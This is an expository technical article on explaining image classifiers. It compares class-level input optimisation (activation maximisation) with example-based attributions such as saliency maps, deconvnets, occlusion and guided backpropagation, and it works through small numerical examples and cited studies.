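# Class-level explanations of neural networks by input optimisation, compared with example-based attributions

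## Two questions to ask of a trained classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of several categories. The input may be a photograph, a stretch of DNA, a molecule or a sentence, and the categories may be breeds of dog or positive and negative opinions of a film. For many such tasks, the classifier is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose results depend on numbers called weights. A training procedure runs labelled examples through the network and adjusts the weights until the outputs mostly match the labels.

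Training can produce a very accurate classifier and leave its makers with little idea of what it has learned. They can read all the weights, but there are often millions of them, and hardly any means anything alone. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to explain what a network has learned in terms of its inputs. They have asked two questions: what does the network associate with a class in general, and what in a particular photograph or sentence produced its response? The two are easy to confuse because the answers to both often come as pictures and because the terminology overlaps. *Feature Visualization* (2017) uses "feature visualization" for work on the general question, but notes that the term has also been used for work on particular examples.

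### From input to logits

A network takes its input as a list of numbers. A colour photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 high has a red, a green and a blue value at every pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total. The network passes these numbers through a series of layers. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk, 2024) describes the standard layer, in which each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its own weights, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The most common such function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Units between the input and the output layer are called hidden units.

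At the end comes one raw score per class, the logit. A network that distinguishes a thousand kinds of object has a thousand logits, and its answer is the class with the largest. Logits have no fixed scale, so a formula called softmax usually turns them into probabilities that sum to one. If sᵢ is the logit of class i, then its probability is

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the classes. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities come to about 67, 24 and 9 percent.

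The last ingredient is the gradient of a logit with respect to the input. It contains one number for each input entry, which is the rate at which the logit would rise if that entry rose slightly and the others stayed fixed. A single backward pass through the network computes the whole gradient. Training uses much the same calculation to adjust the weights, but here the weights stay fixed.

### The class and the example

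If a classifier has a "boat" class, one can ask what pattern of pixels the network associates with boats in general, without reference to a particular photograph. The answer is a class-level explanation, and the main tool for getting one is input optimisation, also known as activation maximisation. The researcher starts from a blank or random input, computes the gradient of the boat logit with respect to the pixels, adjusts the pixels slightly in that direction, and repeats until the logit is high. The result is called the optimised input. The same search works on a hidden unit, and the whole family of methods is usually called feature visualisation.

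One can also take a photograph that the network has labelled "boat" and ask which parts of it produced that response. The answer is an example-based attribution, which gives each pixel or word a number that is positive if that part raised the logit and negative if it lowered it. For photographs, researchers usually display these numbers as a heat map.

A prototype of a class and a heat map for a single input cannot replace each other. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) point out in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* that a prototype is little help with an input near the border between two classes, where one wants to know what in that input counted for and against the classification. A heat map for one image of a sailing boat, in turn, doesn't show how the network would respond to a canoe.

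Input optimisation also requires choosing which number to raise. A class's softmax probability depends on every logit, so it can rise while the class's own logit stays the same. In the example above, lowering the other two logits by 2 each raises the leading class from 67 to 94 percent. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, raised the logit for this reason. *Feature Visualization* also reports better pictures from logits, without a firm explanation, and suggests that softmax may be harder to optimise through. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, give a version of that suggestion that can be checked on paper. The gradient of a softmax probability contains the probability itself as a factor, so a search that starts where the class is very improbable barely moves. Taking the logarithm of the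 probability removes the factor. Raising a logit has a drawback too, because an image that raises the logit for "hartebeest" will probably also raise the one for "impala", a similar-looking antelope, and may raise that one more.

### A linear classifier, worked through

The simplest possible classifier has no hidden units. Let the input be two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and let the score for the class be

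S(x) = 3x₁ − 4x₂

so that the weights are w = (3, −4).

For the class, we look for the input with the highest score. Without a limit on the input's size there is no maximum, because doubling any input with a positive score doubles the score. We therefore allow only inputs of length 10, where length means the square root of x₁² + x₂². The input (10, 0) scores 30, (8, −6) scores 48, and (6, −8) scores 18 + 32 = 50, which is the maximum. The score equals the length of w (which is 5) times the length of x times the cosine of the angle between them, so it is highest when x points in the same direction as w and the cosine is 1.

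A penalty on size can replace the fixed length. To maximise S(x) minus 0.25 times the squared length of x, we set the derivatives to zero. This gives 3 − 0.5x₁ = 0 and −4 − 0.5x₂ = 0, so the answer is again (6, −8). A gradient search starting from (0, 0) with a step size of 1 moves to (3, −4), then (4.5, −6), then (5.25, −7), halving the remaining distance each time. Reducing the penalty from 0.25 to 0.1 changes the answer to (15, −20). The penalty affects only the size of the optimised input, because w sets its direction.

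The example x = (2, 1) has a score of 6 − 4 = 2. The terms of this sum are the attribution, so the first entry contributes 6 and the second contributes −4. Replacing the second entry with zero therefore raises the score by 4.

This case is easy because the gradient of S is (3, −4) at every input, so we can answer both questions with the same pattern w. It gives the direction of the optimised input, and multiplying it entry by entry with an example gives the contributions.

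The two uses of w can still rank the entries differently. The second entry has the larger weight in w, but the first makes the larger contribution in the example. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two investments, the first returning 1.05 dollars per dollar and the second 10. Someone who puts 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second ends up with 115,000, of which 105,000 comes from the first. Ancona and colleagues call the weights "local" and the contributions "global". *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) reverses the two terms, so checking the formula is safer than relying on the label.

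Adding a penalty on distance from an example does not turn a class-level explanation into an explanation of that example. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) explain why in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, and the linear case illustrates it. With a penalty of 0.25 times the squared distance from (2, 1), the search returns (8, −7), which is far from the example. With a penalty of 50 times the squared distance, it returns (2.03, 0.96), which is almost the example itself and so explains nothing.

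Even here, reading w as a picture of the class can also mislead. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) considers inputs built from a signal, present only in the first entry, and a disturbance, present equally in both. A linear model recovers the signal by subtracting the second entry from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). Input optimisation would return a large positive first entry and a large negative second one. But when the signal grows in the data, only the first entry changes, so the signal's pattern is (1, 0). The weights describe how to extract the signal, not what it looks like. Recovering (1, 0) requires data as well as weights. One method, which *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) credits to Haufe and colleagues, is to multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs, a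 table of how the entries vary together. So the −4 in the worked example might mean that the second entry is evidence against the class, but it could equally mean that the second entry carries noise which the classifier subtracts from the first.

### What changes in a deep network

In a network with hidden units, one pattern no longer serves for every input. A ReLU unit contributes only when its sum is positive, so the set of active units, and therefore the gradient, depends on the input. Balestriero and colleagues describe a ReLU network as dividing the input space into flat-sided tiles, with a different linear function in each. The logit is continuous across the borders between tiles, but the gradient changes abruptly there. Even a network of modest size can have an enormous number of tiles.

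Montavon and colleagues give a small example in which three hidden units compute the ReLU of x₁ − x₂, of x₂ − x₁ and of x₁ + x₂, and the output is half their sum. For nonnegative inputs, the output equals the larger of x₁ and x₂. At (2.1, 2) the output is 2.1 and the gradient is (1, 0). At (2, 2.1) the output is also 2.1, but the gradient is (0, 1). Multiplying the gradient by the input, as in the linear case, therefore moves all the credit from x₁ to x₂, although the inputs hardly differ and the output is the same. Samek and colleagues observe that in deep image classifiers the gradient can vary much faster than the prediction, and that the number of jumps in the gradient can, in the worst case, grow exponentially with depth.

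Attribution methods are partly attempts to find a steadier measure than the raw gradient. Some average the gradient along a path from a blank input to the example, and others blank out one part of the input at a time and measure the drop in output. Ancona and colleagues proved that the methods they compared coincide when the model is linear, but they can differ on the small network. At (3, 2), gradient times input gives the first entry a credit of 3. Blanking that entry gives it a credit of only 1, because the second entry then determines the output, which falls from 3 to 2. Both credits are correct, but they measure different things.

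Another difficulty with input optimisation is that a class can have several different best inputs. If the inputs to the small network must be non-negative and of length 10, both (10, 0) and (0, 10) reach the highest score, 10. A search that starts from (2, 1) ends at one of them and a search from (1, 2) ends at the other. Their average, (5, 5), scores only 5, so no single input sums up what the network responds to. Real classes also have distinct appearances, called facets. For example, a classifier for dogs should respond to both a close-up of a face and a whole animal in profile.

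The peaks can also differ in height. If the network computed the larger of x₁ and 2x₂, a search from (3, 1) would still stop at (10, 0), which scores 10, while (0, 10) scores 20. A local maximum is a peak that scores higher than everything nearby, whether or not a higher one exists elsewhere. A deep network's logit can have many local maxima, and the gradient doesn't show whether the search has reached the highest.

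### Realistic inputs and priors

Most lists of 150,528 numbers are not photographs of anything. Pixels drawn at random hardly ever make a meaningful picture, and *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) notes that even a straight blend of two faces generally looks noisy or implausible. Realistic inputs seem to fill only a small, curved region of the space, called the data manifold, and everything outside it is off-manifold. Researchers have not settled how small this region is. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimated that 26 to 43 independent variables are enough to describe ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and that 7 to 13 are enough for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. According to later work cited in *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using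 Diffusion Models* (2025), that method severely underestimates the number. Newer estimates for MNIST include 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, which are still well below 784. The region may also be in separate pieces, since *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) describes evidence that different classes lie on separate manifolds.

Training fits a network's logits to the training examples but does little to constrain them directly on inputs far from realistic ones. For example, suppose that in every realistic input to the linear classifier, the second entry is half the first, as in (2, 1). The highest-scoring realistic input of length 10 is then about (8.9, 4.5), with a score of about 8.9. The optimised input (6, −8) also has length 10, but it scores 50 and resembles nothing in the data.

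The usual remedy is a prior, meaning any constraint or model that steers the search towards inputs resembling real ones. The penalty of 0.25 times the squared length was already a weak prior, equivalent to assuming that the entries of real inputs follow a bell curve around zero. A stronger prior is a model, trained on real data, that estimates how probable any given input is. Montavon and colleagues note that if the search maximises the log of the class probability plus the log of this input probability, Bayes' rule makes the result the most probable input for the class, to the extent that both models are accurate. With a strong prior, however, a picture may look convincing because of the prior rather than the classifier. They advise fitting the prior to the purpose. A tight prior can hide a classifier's faults, so someone checking for them should use a loose one. Learning about the class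 from a classifier that is already trusted requires a prior tight enough to keep the search near real data.

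## Generating an image of a class from an ImageNet network

Simonyan and colleagues were, as far as they knew, the first to apply input optimisation to a classifier trained on ImageNet. They took the method from *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), a technical report by Erhan, Bengio and colleagues at the Université de Montréal, who had used it on hidden units in much smaller networks.

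### Hidden units in small networks

A unit in the first layer has one weight per pixel, so its weights can simply be printed as a picture. Deeper units take their input from other units, and their weights don't line up with pixels. One way round this is to look up the training images that activate a deeper unit most. Erhan and colleagues objected that this leaves open how many images to keep, what they have in common and which part of each one mattered. They searched over all possible inputs instead. If h(x) is the unit's activation (the weighted sum plus the bias, before the nonlinear function), they looked for

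x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

where ‖x‖ is the length of the input and ρ is the average length of the examples in the dataset. For a first-layer unit the answer is proportional to the unit's own weights, as in the linear classifier above, so there the method agrees with printing them.

The search started from an image of random pixels between 0 and 1. Each round computed the gradient of h, moved the image a step in that direction and rescaled it to length ρ. The search stopped when h barely increased. One step size worked for all the units in a layer. The search did not limit pixels to the range of real images. Erhan and colleagues tried such a limit on images of digits and got worse results.

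Their networks had three hidden layers and learned without labels from either 2.5 million distorted handwritten digits (28 × 28 pixels) or 100,000 photograph patches (12 × 12 pixels). For each unit, they ran the search from nine random images and kept the result with the highest activation. To their surprise, most of the nine searches reached roughly the same pattern, with similar activations. Some third-layer patterns looked like distorted digits, and some units trained on photographs responded to corners.

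A pattern that activates one unit might activate many others too. As a check, each optimised pattern was fed back into the network and the responses of all the units were recorded, with a correction for units that respond strongly to nearly everything. The strongest responses mostly came from the unit the pattern was made for.

To explain why the searches agreed, Erhan and colleagues suggested that either they had been consistently lucky or these units had something close to a single peak. But in the same report, when they enlarged the photographic patches to 20 × 20 pixels, the searches no longer converged on one pattern. They suspected that the method had worked earlier because digits and tiny patches are simple data. An ImageNet input has 150,528 numbers, compared with 400 pixels in a 20 × 20 patch.

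Nine searches that agree are weak evidence for a single peak. If a second peak attracted one random start in ten, all nine searches would miss it about 39 percent of the time. Images of random noise are also statistically similar to one another, and none of the nine searches began near a photograph. In later work, Nguyen and colleagues also report that random starts often lead to similar results, but they describe a face-detecting unit in an ImageNet network that responds to both human and lion faces. The agreement may therefore be due as much to similar starting points as to the number of peaks.

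Keeping only the result with the highest activation can mean discarding the clearest image. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied the search to a model that predicts brain responses. For a brain region that responds to faces, repeated searches consistently produced something face-like, but the clearest face did not have the highest activation. The paper recommends choosing a representative image by eye. This gives better illustrations, but the researcher's expectations can influence the choice, so it is safer to show all the results.

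### The 2013 procedure

Each output unit of a classifier corresponds to a named class, so we know in advance which unit to use for a given class. In a network trained without labels, we would have to search for a unit that responds to that class, and there may not be one.

Simonyan and colleagues trained a convolutional network on 1.2 million photographs in 1000 classes from ImageNet's 2013 competition. A convolutional layer applies the same small sets of weights at every position in the image, so it can detect an edge or texture wherever it appears. The network had five such layers, followed by fully connected ones, the last of which produced the 1000 logits. On the competition's validation photographs, the network's top prediction was wrong 39.7 percent of the time, and its top five predictions omitted the correct class 17.7 percent of the time. Any class picture generated from this network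 reflects what it had learned, including whatever caused those errors.

For a class c, they looked for an image I with a high value of

S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S_c(I) is the logit of the class and ‖I‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values. The number λ sets the price of a large pixel value. Erhan and colleagues had fixed the length of the input. Here the length can grow for as long as the gain in the logit exceeds the cost.

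Let g be the gradient of S_c at the current image. (At a real photograph, the same gradient gives a saliency map, a picture of how strongly each pixel affects the class score.) The gradient of the whole objective is g − 2λI, so a step of size η gives

I ← I + η(g − 2λI) = (1 − 2ηλ)I + ηg

Each step fades the whole image by a fixed fraction and adds a little of the gradient. With η = 1 and λ = 0.05, for example, the image loses 10 percent of its strength per step. The full procedure is:

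1. Set every entry of I to zero.
2. Run I through the network and compute g with one backward pass.
3. Update I with the formula above, leaving the network's weights alone.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the objective stops rising.
5. Add the mean training image to I and display the result.

The image stops changing when the fading cancels the addition, at I = g/(2λ). For the linear classifier of the previous section, with weights (3, −4) and λ = 0.25, this gives I = (6, −8) directly. In a deep network, g changes as I changes, so the search has to recompute g at every step, and it finds only a local maximum.

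The procedure starts from an input of zeros and ends by adding the mean image because the network was trained on zero-centred data. The mean image, a pixel-by-pixel average of the training photographs, had been subtracted from every training input. An input of zeros therefore represents the average photograph, a blur with no object in it, rather than a black image. Adding the mean turns the result back into ordinary pixel values. The penalty therefore also measures distance from the average photograph, so it penalises making a pixel darker than average as much as making it brighter by the same amount.

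Starting from an all-zero image makes the procedure repeatable, but it produces only one image per class and does not show whether there are other local maxima. Reproducing the published images exactly would still be hard, since the paper gives neither λ nor the step size.

The squared penalty favours small changes spread over many pixels and discourages a few extreme ones. Changing one pixel by 10 adds as much to the penalty as changing a hundred pixels by 1 each, but if all those pixels have the same gradient, the hundred small changes raise the logit about ten times as much. The penalty does not depend on where the pixels are, so it does nothing to favour smooth outlines over speckle. Searches with so weak a prior can produce images that nobody recognises.

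The published images contain recognisable parts of objects in their class, but they don't look like ordinary photographs. Simonyan and colleagues note that a single image combines different aspects of a class's appearance. Nguyen and colleagues, who compare this method with several successors, observe that an image for "bell pepper" may contain several scattered pieces of pepper instead of one whole pepper.

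They do not establish why the image shows patches of pepper rather than a whole one. The network may have learned only local parts, such as the shiny green skin, and never the shape of a whole pepper. Or it may have learned the shape, but the search, which changes pixels separately, may raise the logit more easily by adding another patch of skin than by forming a whole pepper. The second explanation is plausible because a convolutional network applies the same detectors at every position, so each new patch can add to the logit. The picture can't distinguish between these explanations. A better test would be to cut up photographs of peppers, rearrange the pieces and measure how far the logit falls.

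Simonyan and colleagues supported their 2013 method only with pictures for several classes. They did not measure how well people, or the network itself, could identify the pictures.

### Which score to raise

Simonyan and colleagues also tried raising the softmax probability, and found the results "not visually prominent". They took this as support for their worry that a search can raise a class's probability by lowering the other classes' logits, but the gradients suggest another cause.

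Write gⱼ for the gradient of the logit sⱼ and pⱼ for the probability of class j. The gradients of the three possible targets for class c are

- logit: ∇s_c = g_c
- softmax: ∇p_c = p_c (g_c − Σⱼ pⱼgⱼ)
- log-softmax: ∇log p_c = g_c − Σⱼ pⱼgⱼ

The sum is the average of all the classes' gradients, weighted by their probabilities. It appears in the gradients of both the softmax and the log-softmax, which differ only by the factor p_c and so always point in the same direction. If the other classes alone caused the poor images, optimising the log-softmax should produce poor images too. Nguyen and colleagues report that it works well in practice, so the factor p_c is the more likely cause.

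Two classes are enough to show the size of the effect. The log-softmax gradient then simplifies to (1 − p₁)(g₁ − g₂), and the softmax gradient to p₁(1 − p₁)(g₁ − g₂). Suppose that the target class has a logit of 2 and the other class a logit of 6. The target's probability is e²/(e² + e⁶), or about 0.018. The softmax gradient is therefore about 0.018 times g₁ − g₂, and the log-softmax gradient is about 0.98 times g₁ − g₂, roughly 56 times as large. The factors change as the target's logit rises:

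| Target logit | Other logit | Target probability | Softmax factor | Log-softmax factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

A larger step size doesn't really solve the problem with softmax, because a step that suits the first row is about 14 times too large by the second. The L2 penalty makes the problem worse. A probability can increase by at most 1 over the whole search, while a logit can increase without limit, so a value of λ that works reasonably well for a logit may erase almost any picture when the target is a probability.

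The last row shows a weakness of log-softmax. Once the class's logit is well above the others, the gradient shrinks towards zero and the search adds little more to the image. The gradient of the raw logit doesn't shrink in this way. *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?* (2025), which is about reconstructing training images from a model, cites earlier findings that cross-entropy (log-softmax with the sign reversed) can lead to vanishing gradients. It describes an alternative that raises the target class's logit and lowers the highest competing one. With equal weights, the gradient of this objective is g_c − g_k, where k is the strongest competitor, and it isn't scaled down by a probability. Another variant raises only the target's logit and penalises unusual activations in the last hidden layer, to stop the logit from growing without limit.

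### Telling a hartebeest from an impala

Raising a logit has a cost of its own, which the hartebeest and the impala illustrate. Suppose that an image can vary in only two ways. Let a be the strength of features that both antelopes share, such as a brown coat and slender legs, and b the strength of a feature that counts for the hartebeest and against the impala. Invent two logits:

- hartebeest: 3a + b
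- impala: 4a − b

If the length of (a, b) is limited to 10, as before, the highest hartebeest logit is 31.6, at a = 9.5 and b = 3.2. But the impala logit at that point is 34.8, so the image that maximises the hartebeest logit gets a hartebeest probability of only 4 percent. The shared features raise both logits, but in this example they raise the impala logit more.

With two classes, maximising the log-softmax instead means making the difference between the logits, −a + 2b, as large as possible. The maximum is at a = −4.5 and b = 8.9, where the impala logit has fallen to −26.8 and the hartebeest probability is practically 1. Yet the hartebeest logit is −4.5, lower than the 0 it has when a and b are both zero. The search has removed the antelope and kept the distinguishing mark. Simonyan and colleagues' worry was therefore sound, even if it doesn't explain their poor softmax pictures.

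This is less likely in a network with a thousand classes. The network would classify an image without any antelope features as something else, such as a dog, lorry or teapot, so the search has to keep some of those features. The weighted average in the log-softmax gradient also changes during the search. If all the classes begin about equally probable, the search first adds whatever distinguishes hartebeests from the average class. Later, when the impala class has most of the remaining probability, the search mainly adds what distinguishes hartebeests from impalas.

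An input is selective when it activates the target more than it activates any other unit in the same layer. Selectivity is the right aim for learning how the network distinguishes two similar classes. For two kinds of antelope, Nguyen and colleagues suggest raising one logit while lowering the other. Selectivity is also necessary if the optimised images will be used as labelled training data, since an image labelled "hartebeest" is unsuitable if the network classifies it as an impala. For the broader question of what the network associates with hartebeests, the features they share with similar classes are part of the answer, and maximising the raw logit keeps them. With either objective, it takes almost no computation to run the finished image through the classifier and report the top class, much as Erhan and colleagues did for hidden units.

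### Vision transformers

Many newer image classifiers are vision transformers. These cut an image into square patches, represent each patch as a list of numbers and combine information from all the patches through an operation called attention. Unlike convolutional networks, they have no built-in rule that applies the same local detector across the whole image, so results from convolutional networks may not hold for them.

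Optimising pixels directly, without a prior, gives poor images. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, tried this on CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a caption. They maximised the match with a caption instead of a class logit, but the search was otherwise the same. It produced noise-like patterns, and coherent images appeared only when they built the image from components at many resolutions at once. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) uses the same remedy, because unconstrained pixel searches can exploit quirks of one model and give images that transfer poorly to others. Unconstrained searches also produce noise on convolutional networks, so neither result shows that transformers are worse in this respect.

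In *Sparse Model Inversion* (2024), Hu, Wei and colleagues examined searches that start from noise, minimise cross-entropy and penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, a combination that *Patch Rebirth* (2025) also uses. Recognisable features filled only a small part of the image. Changing the patches that Hu and colleagues identified as foreground reduced the loss from 10.78 to 0.12, which raises the class probability from about 0.002 percent to 89 percent. Changing the background patches reduced the loss only to 10.69. The background stayed close to the initial noise, so it reflects that noise rather than the class. In other cases the search did fill in a background, such as a garden around a sunflower. Hu and colleagues attributed this to spurious features, which accompany a class in the training data without being part of it.

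Other studies still maximise the logit but describe the image as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, and adjust the waves instead of the pixels. This Fourier form reduces fine speckle. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, ran 1000 such steps, with random shifts, rotations and changes of scale, on three convolutional networks and one vision transformer. All four produced red and black spots for the ladybird class and yellow-green clusters for the pineapple. The transformer's pictures were more diffuse and lacked clear boundaries. Zhu and Cangelosi attribute this to attention, which connects distant parts of the image from the first layer on, but they also observe that larger models tend to give more abstract pictures. Their only transformer was also their largest model, with 86 million weights against 4 to 26 million for the others, so the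 comparison can't separate the effect of attention from that of size.

In hidden layers, the choice of unit also matters. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) got high-frequency patterns when they optimised for the numbers used in attention, and much clearer pictures when they optimised for those in the feed-forward layers, which process each patch separately. They suspect that too many concepts share the 768 numbers per patch in attention, whereas the feed-forward layers have 3072.

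In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) gave each network its own finished images to classify. With the Fourier form and a logit target, one large vision transformer assigned only 25 percent of the images to the intended class, and another only 17 percent. Among the convolutional networks, ResNet50 scored 21 percent, DenseNet121 16 percent and ConvNeXt 60 percent. The hartebeest problem is probably not the whole explanation, since Görgün and colleagues found that irrelevant features in the images led to predictions unrelated to the intended class. CLIP, choosing among the class names, correctly labelled 2 and 10 percent of the two transformers' images, against about 65 percent of real photographs. Their own method raised the transformers' scores on the first test to 99.8 and 90 percent, but it matches the hidden activations of real photographs of the class, so some of what makes its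 images recognisable may come from those photographs.

*Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (Gustav, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tested generated medical images with expert readers. The team added a linear classifier to a vision transformer trained on microscope images of tissue, and ran 8192 optimisation steps per class in the Fourier form. Raw logits gave the clearest images. Four pathologists then labelled real and generated images of nine tissue types from the bowel. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.75 for the real images to 0.31 for the generated ones. Fat, lymphocytes, normal bowel lining and tumour remained recognisable, but the pathologists often disagreed over smooth muscle and the connective tissue around tumours, which look alike under the microscope.

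The pictures were even harder to tell apart with eleven types of cancer, and gland-forming cancers from different organs all showed similar glands. Gustav and colleagues attribute the overlap to real similarity between the tissues, and the pathologists also agreed less about real images of these cancers. However, raising a raw logit would bring out shared glands even in a network that separates the cancers well by some smaller feature. Raising the difference between two cancers' logits would be a more direct way to look for such a feature.

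## Tracing activations on test images back to pixels

Input optimisation produces an image that isn't based on any photograph. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) instead started from photographs and traced a network's responses back to the pixels in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, published about a month before Simonyan and colleagues' optimised images. They objected that input optimisation needs a carefully chosen starting point and that its result gives no information about a unit's invariances, the changes to an input that leave the response intact. A unit that detects dog faces may respond to many breeds at many angles, and one picture can't show that range.

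### The deconvnet, step by step

The network they examined was close to the one Krizhevsky and colleagues used to win the 2012 ImageNet competition. In its convolutional layers, each small set of weights is a filter, and the grid of one filter's responses is a feature map. Some layers then shrink the maps by max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small region.

A deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, runs these operations in reverse:

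1. Run a photograph forward through the network. In each pooling region, record which position held the largest value. Zeiler and Fergus call this record a switch.
2. Choose one activation in the layer of interest and set all the others in that layer to zero.
3. Unpool: put each value back at the position in its switch and fill the rest of the region with zeros.
4. Rectify: set negative values to zero.
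5. Filter: apply the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally, to get a reconstruction of the layer below.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 down to the pixels.

Suppose a pooling region contains the values 1, 5, 2 and 0. Pooling keeps only the 5 on the way up, and the switch records its position, which is second. If a signal of 3 later comes down to this region, unpooling turns it into 0, 3, 0, 0.

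Zeiler and Fergus included step 4 because ReLUs keep every feature map non-negative in the forward pass, and they wanted the reconstructed maps to be non-negative too. Most of the later criticism concerns this step.

The deconvnet needs no training because it reuses the classifier's filters. It does need a photograph to set the switches, and its output resembles a small piece of that photograph with some structures emphasised. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) could test the method without switches because they had trained an ImageNet network without max pooling. With no photograph, the deconvnet still produced patterns for the first three layers, but nothing sharp or recognisable for higher ones. They suggest that higher units tolerate so much variation that no single image maximally activates them. But searches do find recognisable images for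 class logits, so part of the problem may be that the deconvnet makes a single downward pass and can't correct its output as a search can.

### The nine strongest activations

For each feature map, Zeiler and Fergus found the nine strongest activations in ImageNet's validation photographs and projected each one down to pixels. They printed the projections beside the corresponding patches of the photographs. Second-layer maps responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, and third-layer maps responded to textures such as mesh. Fourth-layer maps responded to more class-specific features, such as dog faces and birds' legs. Fifth-layer maps responded to whole objects in varied poses, such as keyboards and dogs.

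The top nine patches for one fifth-layer feature map had little in common. The projections showed that the map responded to the grass in the background, not the objects in front. Without the projections, a viewer would probably have looked for a common theme among the objects. Covering the grass and seeing the activation fall would confirm this more strongly than the pictures do.

Zeiler and Fergus also used the pictures to revise the network. In Krizhevsky and colleagues' design, the first layer moved filters of 11 × 11 pixels across the image 4 pixels at a time (a stride of 4). These filters captured very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between. Projections from the second layer contained aliasing, false patterns that arise when a grid samples fine detail too coarsely. Zeiler and Fergus reduced the filters to 7 × 7 and the stride to 2, which gives about four times as many positions.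 The error on the validation photographs fell from 40.5 to 38.4 percent for the network's top prediction, and from 18.1 to 16.5 percent for its top five.

This is a practical success, but it doesn't show that every projection is accurate, because the lower error justifies the change whatever prompted it. First-layer filters can be displayed as images without a deconvnet, so only the aliasing in the second layer needed one to be seen. The filter size and the stride changed together, so their separate effects can't be determined from the error rates.

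### Covering parts of a photograph

Zeiler and Fergus tested whether the classifier used the object or its surroundings by sliding a grey square across a photograph and recording the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. The network's top prediction became "tennis ball" when the face was covered and the ball was visible.

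They also recorded the activation of the strongest fifth-layer feature map. This activation fell when the square covered the structure shown in the map's projection, which supports the deconvnet pictures. But the other two examples show that even an accurate trace of the strongest hidden activation can miss what decided the class. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map responded to text on the car, while the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. In the other photograph, the strongest map responded to faces, but the classification depended on a dog.

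Occlusion changes the input and measures the result, so it needs no assumptions about how to send a signal backwards, but it does require choosing what replaces the covered pixels. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the colour of the covering square affected which regions seemed important. A plain square also has edges, and convolutional networks are very sensitive to edges, so their software also offers random pixels.

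### Saliency maps

Simonyan and colleagues presented a second method in the same paper as their optimised class images. Near a given photograph I₀, a class logit is approximately linear:

S_c(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w is the gradient of S_c at I₀

Every pixel has three entries in w, one per colour. The saliency map M keeps the largest of the three after removing their signs:

M(i, j) = max over colours k of |w(i, j, k)|

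If a pixel's gradient is 0.2 for red, −0.7 for green and 0.1 for blue, its saliency is 0.7, the largest absolute value. A small change to a bright pixel in the map would therefore alter the logit a lot, but it could raise or lower it, so the map does not distinguish evidence for the class from evidence against it.

Computing the map takes one backward pass. Simonyan and colleagues averaged the maps from ten crops and reflections of each photograph, then used them to draw boxes around objects in ImageNet's 2013 localisation competition. Their error was 46.4 percent, against 29.9 percent for the winner. They had trained the network without object positions, so the maps contain some information about where objects are.

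They also proved that the saliency map and the deconvnet are nearly the same calculation. Sending a gradient back through a convolution means applying the flipped filter, as in step 5 above. Sending it back through max pooling means returning it to the position of the largest value, which is what the switch does. The methods differ only at the ReLU. Let z be the sum that entered the ReLU on the way up and R the signal that arrives from above on the way down:

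- gradient: pass R on if z > 0, otherwise pass on 0
- deconvnet: pass R on if R > 0, otherwise pass on 0
- guided backpropagation: pass R on if z > 0 and R > 0, otherwise pass on 0

Springenberg and colleagues introduced guided backpropagation, which combines the other two rules. It gave much sharper pictures than either and worked equally well with and without switches. They noted that neither guided backpropagation nor the deconvnet computes a true gradient.

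### Three ReLU units, worked through

Take two pixels with the values x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, and three hidden units:

- A = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) = ReLU(3) = 3
- B = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) = ReLU(1) = 1
- C = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) = ReLU(−1) = 0

Let the logit for "cat" be 2A − 3B + 4C, which equals 3. The signals that come down to the three units are the weights 2, −3 and 4. Each rule lets some of them through, and the units' own weights then carry them to the pixels:

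| Method | Passed by A | Passed by B | Passed by C | Result for (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | −3 | 0 | (−1, 5) |
| Deconvnet | 2 | 0 | 4 | (−2, 6) |
| Guided backpropagation | 2 | 0 | 0 | (2, 2) |

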